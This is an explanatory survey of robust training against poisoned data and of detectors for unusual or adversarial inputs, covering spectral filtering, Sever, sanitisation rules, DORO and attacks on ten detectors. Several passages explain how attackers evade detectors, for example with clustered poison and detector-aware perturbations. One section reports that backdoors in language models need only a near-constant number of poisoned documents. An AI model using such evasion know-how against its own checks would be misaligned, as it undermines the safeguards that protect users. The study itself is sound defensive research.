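A training example usually has thousands of values, and the simplest way to extend the median to such data is to take the median of each value separately. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* why this gets weaker as the number of values, d, grows. They assume an attacker can inspect the clean data and replace a share α of it with anything. If the data follow a bell curve, the attacker can shift each median by an amount proportional to α, so the total error can be proportional to α√d.

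Suppose each example has d = 10,000 values, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker controls a fraction α = 1% of the examples. The median of each value moves by only about 0.013, but the combined error is about 1.3. Without an attack, the ordinary mean of a million examples would be off by about 0.1. The Tukey median is defined using every direction instead of one value at a time, and its error stays proportional to α for any d. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so it is impractical for data like this.

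Deleting distant examples does not work either. Clean examples are about √d, or 100, away from the true mean, because small deviations in 10,000 values add up. An attacker can place all the outliers at a distance of 100 in one direction, so that none is unusually far away but together they shift the mean by 1% of 100, which is 1.

### Spectral filtering

This attack does show up in the variance along the direction of the shift. Clean data have a variance of 1 in that direction, and the outliers add about 0.01 × 100², or 100. In general, a share α of the examples can shift the mean by δ only if they lie δ/α away on average in that direction, which adds at least α × (δ/α)², or δ²/α, to the variance.

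Spectral filtering uses this to find the outliers that matter:

1. Compute the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of values varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and use the mean of the remaining examples.
4. Otherwise, remove the examples that lie unusually far out in that direction, or give them less weight, and return to step 1.

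If the filter runs until the extra variance is below 1, the remaining outliers can shift the mean by at most about √0.01, or 0.1, however large d is. Some error is unavoidable even with unlimited data, because an attacker can make samples from two slightly different distributions look identical.

The filter does not need to find every outlier. Those scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell apart from clean examples, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Step 4 also removes some clean examples. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes this step as a statistical test that looks for a cut-off beyond which there are many more examples than clean data would produce. Most examples beyond such a cut-off are outliers.

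The method requires many examples and a rough idea of how much the clean data vary. If nothing is known about the clean data except a limit on their variance, it needs about d/α examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is a million in the example above.

### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues extended spectral filtering from estimating means to training models. When training ends, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is close to zero. Outliers can keep the parameters at the wrong values only if their gradients cancel those of the clean examples, so the outliers' gradients must be large and point in similar directions.

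Sever trains a model in the usual way and computes the gradient of the loss for each example. It finds the direction in which these gradients vary most and scores each example by the squared distance of its gradient from the average along that direction. It then removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

If σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction, Sever finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most about σ√α, regardless of the number of parameters. For a convex loss, this also limits how far the loss can be from its minimum. The guarantee is weak if clean gradients vary greatly in a few directions, because poisoned examples can go undetected there. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that such data are common in practice, although the data sets they tested did not have this problem.

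Sever was tested with a support vector machine on the Enron spam collection, which has 4,137 training emails described by 5,116 word counts. The outliers came from an existing attack designed to get past common detectors. The test error on clean data was 3%. With outliers equal to 1% of the clean data, Sever's test error was at most 7.4% across all the attack settings, while the worst errors of the simpler defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

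With 3% outliers, Sever's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. Some outliers were classified correctly at first, so their gradient was zero and Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six problematic attacks.

Sever also did better than the other methods on a regression task that predicts the activity of possible drugs. With 10% outliers, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data. Under attacks tuned to fool them, most of the simpler detectors did worse than using no detector. They removed mainly good examples, which increased the outliers' share of the remaining data.

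In these tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true share of outliers to set the number of examples to remove. This favours the defender, who would have to guess that share in practice. On the spam data, they chose the most damaging settings of an existing attack instead of designing a new one around Sever's score, so a better-informed attacker might do more harm.

### Five sanitisation rules

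The spam attack came from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They had tested five simpler rules for finding suspicious examples:

- The distance rule removes examples far from the average of their class, called its centre.
- The slab rule does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres.
- The loss rule trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst.
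- The subspace rule finds a small set of directions that capture most of the variation in the data, and removes examples that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour rule removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each rule calculates its scores from the data it is supposed to clean, so an attacker may be able to corrupt the detector as well as the model.

### Corrupting the detector

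*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) measured how much this matters when the distance and slab rules are used together. It compared a realistic detector, which estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, with an "oracle" that uses the true centres. Real defenders don't have the true centres, but the oracle shows how well the rules could work if the attacker couldn't influence them.

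For the oracle, they could limit the damage from every possible attack at once. Let α be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any fixed weights w, define

U(w) = mean loss on the clean data + α × the largest loss of any example the detector would accept.

Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than the total at the weights w. The total at w is at most U(w), because U(w) already includes the most loss that accepted poisoned examples could add. The trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total loss, so it is also at most U(w).

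For example, suppose some weights have a mean clean loss of 0.03 and no acceptable example has a loss above 0.2. With α at 0.3, the trained model's mean loss on clean data is at most 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples. This limit applies only approximately to new data, because it assumes that the training set is large enough to represent new data and that the detector removes few important clean examples.

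On MNIST-1-7, where the task is to tell handwritten ones from sevens, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 7% error for the oracle at α = 0.3. The attacks they tried caused at most 4%. But when the detector estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40%. The attack placed nearly all the poison in one spot, which shifted one centre and so rotated the line between the two. The slab rule then measured distance in the wrong direction and accepted poison that the oracle would have rejected.

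This attack needed a lot of poisoned data. When α was 0.05 or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that the realistic detector kept the damage small on MNIST-1-7. The comparison suggests that a defender should, if possible, fit the detector to data that has been checked separately.

Even the oracle, a detector that poisoned data cannot corrupt, can fail. On the IMDB collection of film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite this defence. Each review is described by counts of 89,527 words, most of which have little bearing on whether the review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues think this gives an attacker many ways to alter a review without moving it far from its class centre.

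### Why coordinated points look normal

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past all five rules by adding poisoned data equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. In the Enron experiment, that limit is about 124 poisoned emails.

Their attacks put the poisoned examples very close together, which defeats three of the rules:

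- Six identical emails each have five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the nearest-neighbour rule accepts them however far they are from everything else.
- A tight cluster can pull the subspace towards itself, so that its members no longer lie far outside it.
- The model has a strong incentive to fit the cluster, because fitting one member means fitting them all. The poisoned examples then have low losses, and the loss rule keeps them.

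An outlier detector flags examples that are unlike the others, so it works best when bad examples arise independently. An attacker can evade it by adding many similar bad examples, so that each one resembles others in the data. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that they differ but stay close together.

Clustering the poisoned examples does not get them past the distance and slab rules, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class centre. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful positions within the accepted region. The two techniques can be combined without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that for a support vector machine with two classes and a fixed, convex accepted region, copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, can produce any model that many different ones can.

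The attacker still has to find examples that will mislead the training, and retraining the model to test each candidate would be slow. Two of the three attacks therefore start by choosing a bad model. The attacker trains on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples, which gives "decoy" parameters that do badly on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that has a low loss under the decoy parameters and leads the defender's training towards them. One of these attacks reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, while an attack that adjusted the poison by following gradients took 286 minutes.

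The strongest attack raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, even against whichever of the five rules worked best. The rules stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so a defender who had tested only those attacks would have thought the data were safe.

The damage depended heavily on the dataset. The gradient-based attack raised the error from 1% to 8% when the task was to distinguish dogs from fish, but had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7. The loss rule also limited the damage considerably when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or stopped training after one pass through the data. An attacker could allow for these differences by choosing poison with an even lower loss.

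### Regularisation under poisoning

Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the weights can make poisoning worse, even though it reduces the effect that any single example can have. They prepared attacks on the Enron dataset for a penalty weight of 0.09 and varied the defender's actual penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. When the defender used the distance rule, test error generally rose with the penalty. The rule removes the same examples whatever the penalty is, so the increase came entirely from the training.

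Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model has less freedom to fit the poisoned and clean data at the same time. A more flexible model can fit the labels of a small cluster of poisoned examples and still classify most genuine emails correctly, whereas a heavily penalised one makes more errors on the clean examples when it fits the poisoned ones.

However, a stronger penalty can help the loss rule, because any poison the model can no longer fit has a high loss and the rule removes it. A weak penalty is not a reliable defence either. With a penalty of 0.009, the gradient-based attack caused less than 10% error against the distance rule, but the strongest attack still caused 22%.

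The equivalence described earlier between regularisation and robust optimisation does not apply to data poisoning, because the attacker adds new examples and chooses their labels instead of altering existing inputs.

### Worst-case training and outliers

Robust optimisation can also conflict with outlier removal. Some forms of distributionally robust optimisation give more weight to examples with high losses because these may belong to a group on which the model performs poorly. Outlier removal gives such examples less weight or none, because they may be errors. A high loss alone does not show which explanation is right.

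In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) study this conflict when the training examples have no group labels. One common method minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction q of training examples with the highest loss. This protects every group that makes up at least a fraction q of the data, because such a group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR.

Suppose a training set has 90 easy examples with a loss of 0.1 each, eight from a minority group with a loss of 1 each, and two mislabelled ones with a loss of 5 each. If q is 10%, CVaR training uses only the ten examples with the highest loss. Compared with ordinary training, this raises the minority group's weight from 8% to 80%, but it also raises the mislabelled examples' weight from 2% to 20%.

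Zhai and colleagues saw the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With 5,049 training records, CVaR and a related method were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 records, the two robust methods became accurate and stable.

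This experiment can't show that the removed records were errors, because the procedure would also delete genuine but difficult cases. Zhai and colleagues got clearer evidence by reversing 20% of the labels in the reduced data set. Ordinary training became only slightly worse, but both robust methods became much less accurate and stable.

Their compromise, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), sorts the examples in each batch by loss, ignores a chosen share with the highest losses, and minimises the worst-case loss on the rest. In the example above, ignoring the top 2% removes both mislabelled examples. The ten remaining examples with the highest losses are then the eight from the minority group and two easy ones.

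DORO improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS, celebrity photographs and online comments. But the user has to choose what share of the data to ignore without knowing how many outliers there are. In the example, ignoring the top 10% would remove the entire minority group along with the wrong labels. DORO also relies on outliers having the highest losses, and the coordinated attacks on Enron and IMDB were designed to keep their examples from standing out in this way.

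*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) avoids the conflict by treating the two problems separately. It assumes that an attacker corrupts a share α of the data before training, and that the distribution may then change before the model is used. It measures the change in distribution with the Wasserstein distance. As described earlier, the worst-case loss then equals the average loss plus a penalty on the model's weights, so high-loss examples get no extra emphasis. To handle the corruption, it uses a robust estimate of the mean, like the one spectral filtering provides, wherever training needs an average over the clean inputs.

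Their estimate of the worst-case loss has an error proportional to √α, and they describe this as the first rigorous guarantee that an efficient algorithm can achieve for both problems together. The guarantee covers models with a linear score and a convex loss whose slope is bounded, but not deep networks. The penalty also does nothing specific for small groups, which were the reason for using CVaR.

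### Poisoned data in deep learning

Sever's theory allows for the non-convex losses of neural networks, but its published tests used linear models. One obstacle for large networks is the size of the gradients. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so comparing full gradients across a large data set is impractical. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest first training a network to produce a smaller set of useful features and filtering those, but the network would have to learn these features without the same outliers distorting them.

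Attackers may also want to cause specific errors rather than a high average error. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a bright sticker on a road sign. Sever guarantees a nearly optimal average loss on clean data (if the loss is convex), but clean data rarely contain the trigger, so a model could meet the guarantee and still have a backdoor. Targeted attacks can need very few poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues cite an attack that caused an error on one chosen test image with about 50 poisoned training images. Some targeted attacks use examples that an expert would consider correctly labelled, so checking the labels by hand would not reveal them.

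Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same at every size, although earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model.

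The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it. As a data set grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents should get harder to detect with filters that rely on statistics of the whole set, because outliers at a given distance from the mean add variance in proportion to their share of the data. A filter's success against the 1% or 3% poison used in the Enron tests is therefore weak evidence that it would find a backdoor in a large language model's training data.

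## Can unusual or attacked inputs be detected when the model is used?

Data sanitisation looks for outliers before training, but a detector can also check each input the finished model receives. It may look for adversarial examples or for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. Detectors find many natural out-of-distribution inputs, but an attacker who knows about the detector can usually evade it.

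Practitioners seem to worry more about unfamiliar inputs than about attacks. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 people with experience of such systems to choose the five main problems with models in use. Nineteen chose silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without warning, 17 chose out-of-distribution data and nine chose adversarial attacks. The sample was small and limited to people the researchers could easily reach. Abdelkader and colleagues suggest that models return an error code when an input fails a check, so that other software does not rely on the prediction.

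### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score, which in this section is high for normal inputs and low for suspicious ones. If the score is below a threshold, the system rejects the input or refers it to a person. Designers usually set the threshold using normal data, since they rarely know what the unusual inputs will look like. *MM++* (2026), for example, sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and raises false alarms on the other 5%.

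The miss rate is the share of unusual inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold. Papers call it FPR95 because they count "normal" as the positive result. A second measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unusual one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unusual inputs. One described below has an AUROC of 91% but misses 32% of them.

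Neither measure reflects how rare the unusual inputs are. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 inputs a system receives are attacked, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 95 attacked inputs but also raises 4,995 false alarms among the 99,900 normal ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

If the detector still caught 95% of attacks, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would make about 9% of the alarms real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends that researchers report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Even a 1% false alarm rate could be too high for a system that receives millions of inputs a day.

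### Four common scores

Many detectors compute their score from a classifier that has already been trained. *ICONIC-444* (2026) notes that this is especially useful in practice because it doesn't require retraining the model or collecting examples of unfamiliar inputs. Four scores are particularly common.

The simplest score for detecting unusual inputs is the classifier's highest class probability. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99%, the input is probably similar to its training data, but if its top label gets only 30%, the input may not be.

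The energy score uses the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. With class scores s₁, …, s_K, it is

log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

which is close to the highest class score if that score is well above the rest. (Some papers define energy with a minus sign.) Class scores of (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) give identical probabilities, with over 99.9% for the first label, because only the differences between class scores affect the probabilities. Their energy scores are about 10 and 2. Energy can therefore flag an input that produces weak evidence for every class, even if the probabilities look confident.

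The other two scores use the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from z to the average features μ of each class and uses the nearest class. It adjusts for how much the features normally vary:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where Σ is the features' covariance matrix. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4, a difference of 2 counts as 4 units in the first and only half a unit in the second. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances, as *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) describes.

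The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example. It does not require each class to form a single cluster around its average, but the system has to store and search the training features. For both distance scores, a larger distance means a more unusual input.

### Results on natural images

OpenOOD, a standard set of tests, divides out-of-distribution images into near and far. Near images resemble the training images but show different things, while far images also differ in style or setting. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and the far images include handwritten digits and textures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports these AUROCs.

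| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |

When a classifier has 100 classes to learn, each score puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. According to *COMBOOD* (2026), nearest neighbours did best in OpenOOD's own comparison of scores for classifiers that are already trained. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term to the Mahalanobis distance that measures how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, it had the best results on every test set except one of textures, where Mahalanobis++ was slightly better.

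The best score also depends on the network and the data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares scores on several ImageNet classifiers. In MobileNetV3-L, energy averaged an AUROC of 82.9% and the highest probability 80.4%. In ConvNeXt-B, energy fell to 57.4%, little better than guessing, while the highest probability stayed at 80.3%. On three sets of medical images, *MARVEL* (2026) found that the highest probability reached 85–92% and both distance scores only 68–73%. Its networks used a special training method, so this ranking may not apply to other medical classifiers. A designer who picks the winner of a public comparison without testing it on their own network could end up with a nearly useless detector.

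Detection scores also miss many unfamiliar images. With a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the highest-probability score missed 75% of them and the energy score missed 69%. *BootOOD* (2025) says that progress often stalls on images that resemble the known classes, because the network's features for the two kinds of image overlap.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks almost always become more confident, rather than less, when an input moves far enough from the training data.

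A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Suppose an input x is multiplied by a growing number t. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, beyond some value of t, the scaled input stays within a single linear piece. The class scores there are

t × Vx + a,

where the matrix V and the vector a no longer change. If one class has a larger value in Vx than the others, its lead grows in proportion to t, and its probability approaches 100%.

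For example, suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.5t. The preferred class gets a probability of 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20, even though the input looks less and less like the training data. Energy can fail in the same way, because it also rises if the highest class score keeps growing.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images cannot be scaled without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that scaling an image therefore cannot push confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem still undermines the assumption that models must be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

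Hein and colleagues' remedy is a form of robust optimisation. During training, they take inputs from outside the training distribution, search the area around each for the point where the network is most confident, and penalise the confidence there. They report that this greatly reduces confidence far from the training data while keeping the error on the original task about the same. Another remedy, from the 2023 paper on far-away data, adds a class designed to dominate the others far from the training data.

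A detector that gives low confidence on unfamiliar images can still fail when attacked. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report that, under attack, Hein and colleagues' method and a similar one had average miss rates above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial examples against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew how it had been trained but did not have the detector itself, and the third knew all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that produced a chosen wrong label, rather than setting a fixed limit on perturbation size.

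Their basic method for informed attackers combines the classifier and the detector into a single function, with the alarm as an extra label that scores highest exactly when the detector would reject the input. An ordinary attack on this function that aims for any other wrong label then fools both the classifier and the detector.

Some detectors were networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST, two of them caught at least 98% of the examples made by an attacker who did not know about them. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, even against attackers who did not know about them, these detectors could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of normal images.

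Another detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images that turned out to come from the way MNIST was made. MNIST digits are centred, so the pixels near the border are almost always black, and typical attacks make them slightly lighter. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

A third kind of detector measures how densely training examples of the predicted class surround the input's features, much like the nearest-neighbour score. On MNIST, it raised the average length of the perturbations an informed attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more normal than the original images.

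Blurring an image before classifying it corrected about 80% of the weakest adversarial examples when the attacker did not expect it. But blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can treat it as an extra layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the perturbations needed to fool the network were no larger than those needed without blurring.

The best detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose predictions varied. It caught 95% of uninformed attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then searched for perturbations that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations were about five times larger than usual but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner say this was the only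 one of the ten detectors they did not completely break.

Attackers did not need to know a detector's exact parameters to fool it. In one test, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. Adversarial examples made for the attacker's copy of a detector fooled the defender's version 98% of the time.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that removes noise from an image and raises an alarm if the image's label changes. It caught 95% of the examples made by attackers who did not know about it, but attackers who did know succeeded 67% of the time. Against the uninformed attackers, 97.8% of its alarms were real, but that figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the test images were attacked, the detector raised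 false alarms on about 2% of clean images. At that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be real if one image in 1,000 were attacked.

More recent detectors have the same weakness. *TriScore* (2026) combines three signals to detect out-of-distribution inputs and was also tested against adversarial examples, at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms. An attack that ignored the detector caused undetected errors on 16% of inputs for a Swin-T classifier and 77% for a ResNet-50. An attack that took the detector into account raised these figures to 99% and 96%. The second attack's success depended heavily on a weight that controlled how much effort went into avoiding detection. With too high a weight, the Swin-T figure was only 22%, so testing only that weight would have made the detector look fairly strong. The paper says that TriScore is not robust to this attack.

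Detectors that use distances instead of confidence can also be evaded. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies unusually large perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of about 12. A Mahalanobis detector detected all of them until the attack included a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. It then detected none, even though the perturbations were still large, and at least 99% of the attacks still worked.

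### Making unfamiliar inputs look normal

An attacker can also disguise an out-of-distribution input as a normal one, for example by altering a picture of an unknown object so that the classifier labels it confidently. The opposite attack makes normal inputs look out-of-distribution, so that the system rejects them or overwhelms its human reviewers with false alarms.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both attacks using 40-step PGD. They also proposed a defence called ROSS, which can be added to any existing score:

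1. Make 25 copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the existing score for every copy and take the median, m.
3. Measure how much the scores vary, using the median distance from m. Call this v.
4. If m is above a cut-off c, increase the score to c + (m − c)(1 + 0.05/v). Otherwise, use m itself.

The cut-off is the value of m that 95% of normal inputs exceed. Suppose it is 0.6, and two inputs both have a median of 0.8. If v is 0.01 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, their final scores are 1.8 and 0.9. Stoica and colleagues add this bonus because the scores of unfamiliar inputs tend to change more under noise. As with bad readings in a data set, a few extreme scores have little effect on the median, so an attacker has to change the scores of about half the noisy copies.

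The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 when the attack makes unfamiliar inputs look normal. The fDBD score estimates how far an input's features are from the decision boundary.

| Score | AUROC, 2/255 | AUROC, 4/255 | AUROC, 8/255 | Miss rate, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 99.99% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 99.99% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% | 99.6% |
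| ROSS with highest probability | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% | 89.8% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 82.0% |

An AUROC of 3.8% is far worse than guessing, since the detector scores a disguised unfamiliar image as more normal than a real normal image about 96% of the time. ROSS is a large improvement, but at a budget of 8/255 it still misses at least 82% of the disguised images. On CIFAR-100, its best AUROC at this budget was 44.7%, with a miss rate of 86%.

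ROSS works about equally well against both kinds of attack. An earlier method, PRO, searches for small perturbations that lower an input's score. This partly undoes an attack that lowers the scores of normal inputs, but it protects much less against an attack that raises scores. At 8/255, one version of PRO had an AUROC of 56.0% against the score-lowering attack and 10.5% against the score-raising one.

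The added noise worsens detection when there is no attack. In one version of ROSS, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to the recommended 0.1 lowered the AUROC on unattacked inputs from 91.2% to 84.7% and raised the miss rate from 32% to 46%. A system that rarely faces attacks would therefore miss about 1.4 times as many unfamiliar inputs, though Stoica and colleagues call this sacrifice minimal. The extra computing time is small because a graphics processor can handle all 25 copies together. Each image took about 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

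Most of ROSS's performance probably comes from the median. The bonus in step 4 cannot move an input from one side of the cut-off to the other, so it should hardly affect the miss rate if test data resemble the data used to set the cut-off. On unattacked CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images, ROSS and the median alone had almost the same miss rates, but on CIFAR-10 the bonus reduced the miss rate from 54% to 46%. Stoica and colleagues do not report results for the median alone under attack, so its contribution to ROSS's robustness is uncertain.

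The attacks in the table targeted the original score, not ROSS. When Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS directly, using five noisy copies at 4/255, the attack was weaker, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They attribute this to noisy gradient estimates. A better attack on ROSS might therefore lower the figures in the table.

Adversarial training seems to do much better, although the evidence is less convincing. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that PGD at 8/255 reduced the AUROC of an ordinary Mahalanobis detector from 96.8% to 73.6%. The AUROC of their own method, which combines adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour score, fell only from 95.8% to 94.7%. But they used standard attacks from a software toolbox, which may not have targeted the detector's score. The test was not a worst case, because on CIFAR-100 PGD slightly raised their method's AUROC, from 87.3% to 88.1%.

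A stricter test gave much lower figures. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a robust detector of faulty products using an attack that accounted for every part of the defence. At 8/255, the detector's AUROC was between 55% and 67% on three image datasets.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector robust at a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, although this classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag the input, not find the right label.

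Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbation within ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

The new classifier receives an image x′, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original x. It works as follows:

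1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

The proof has two cases. If step 1 gives a label, the label is correct because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. The search might find a different image first, but that image is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, the image is within ε of x, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

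Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct about half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. This detector is robust at ε on every image where the classifier was robust at ε/2. It may reject the other images even when nobody has altered them, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. Being able to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the perturbation budget a model can withstand.

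Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. Suppose one paper describes a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another describes a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equivalent. Most researchers would doubt the first, because the best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%, but they might be less suspicious of the second.

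He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy directly, he subtracted the missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary classification errors from 100%, which if anything understates the paper's claim. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best known at the time. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that size, 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Another paper claimed at least 74% robust accuracy on MNIST against perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would often let an attacker turn one digit into another.

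These comparisons do not prove the claims false, but later attacks broke many of the detectors. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

Limits on robust classifiers carry over to detectors as well. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy when the attacker can change each feature by 0.06. A detector with the same clean accuracy is therefore limited to 19% at a budget of 0.12. (Tramèr's paper says that such limits apply to detectors at half the original budget, but the theorem supports them only at twice that budget.)

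The theorem leaves open whether a fast, robust detector could exist when no equally fast classifier does. Step 2 must search a region with thousands of dimensions, and no known method does this both efficiently and reliably for a neural network. Tramèr doubts that this difference in computing time explains the detectors' impressive results. The new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and a shortage of data seems to be the main obstacle to robust classification, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. Nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust just by giving it more computing time per input. Someone could still find a way, so this argument makes the detectors' results suspect without disproving them.

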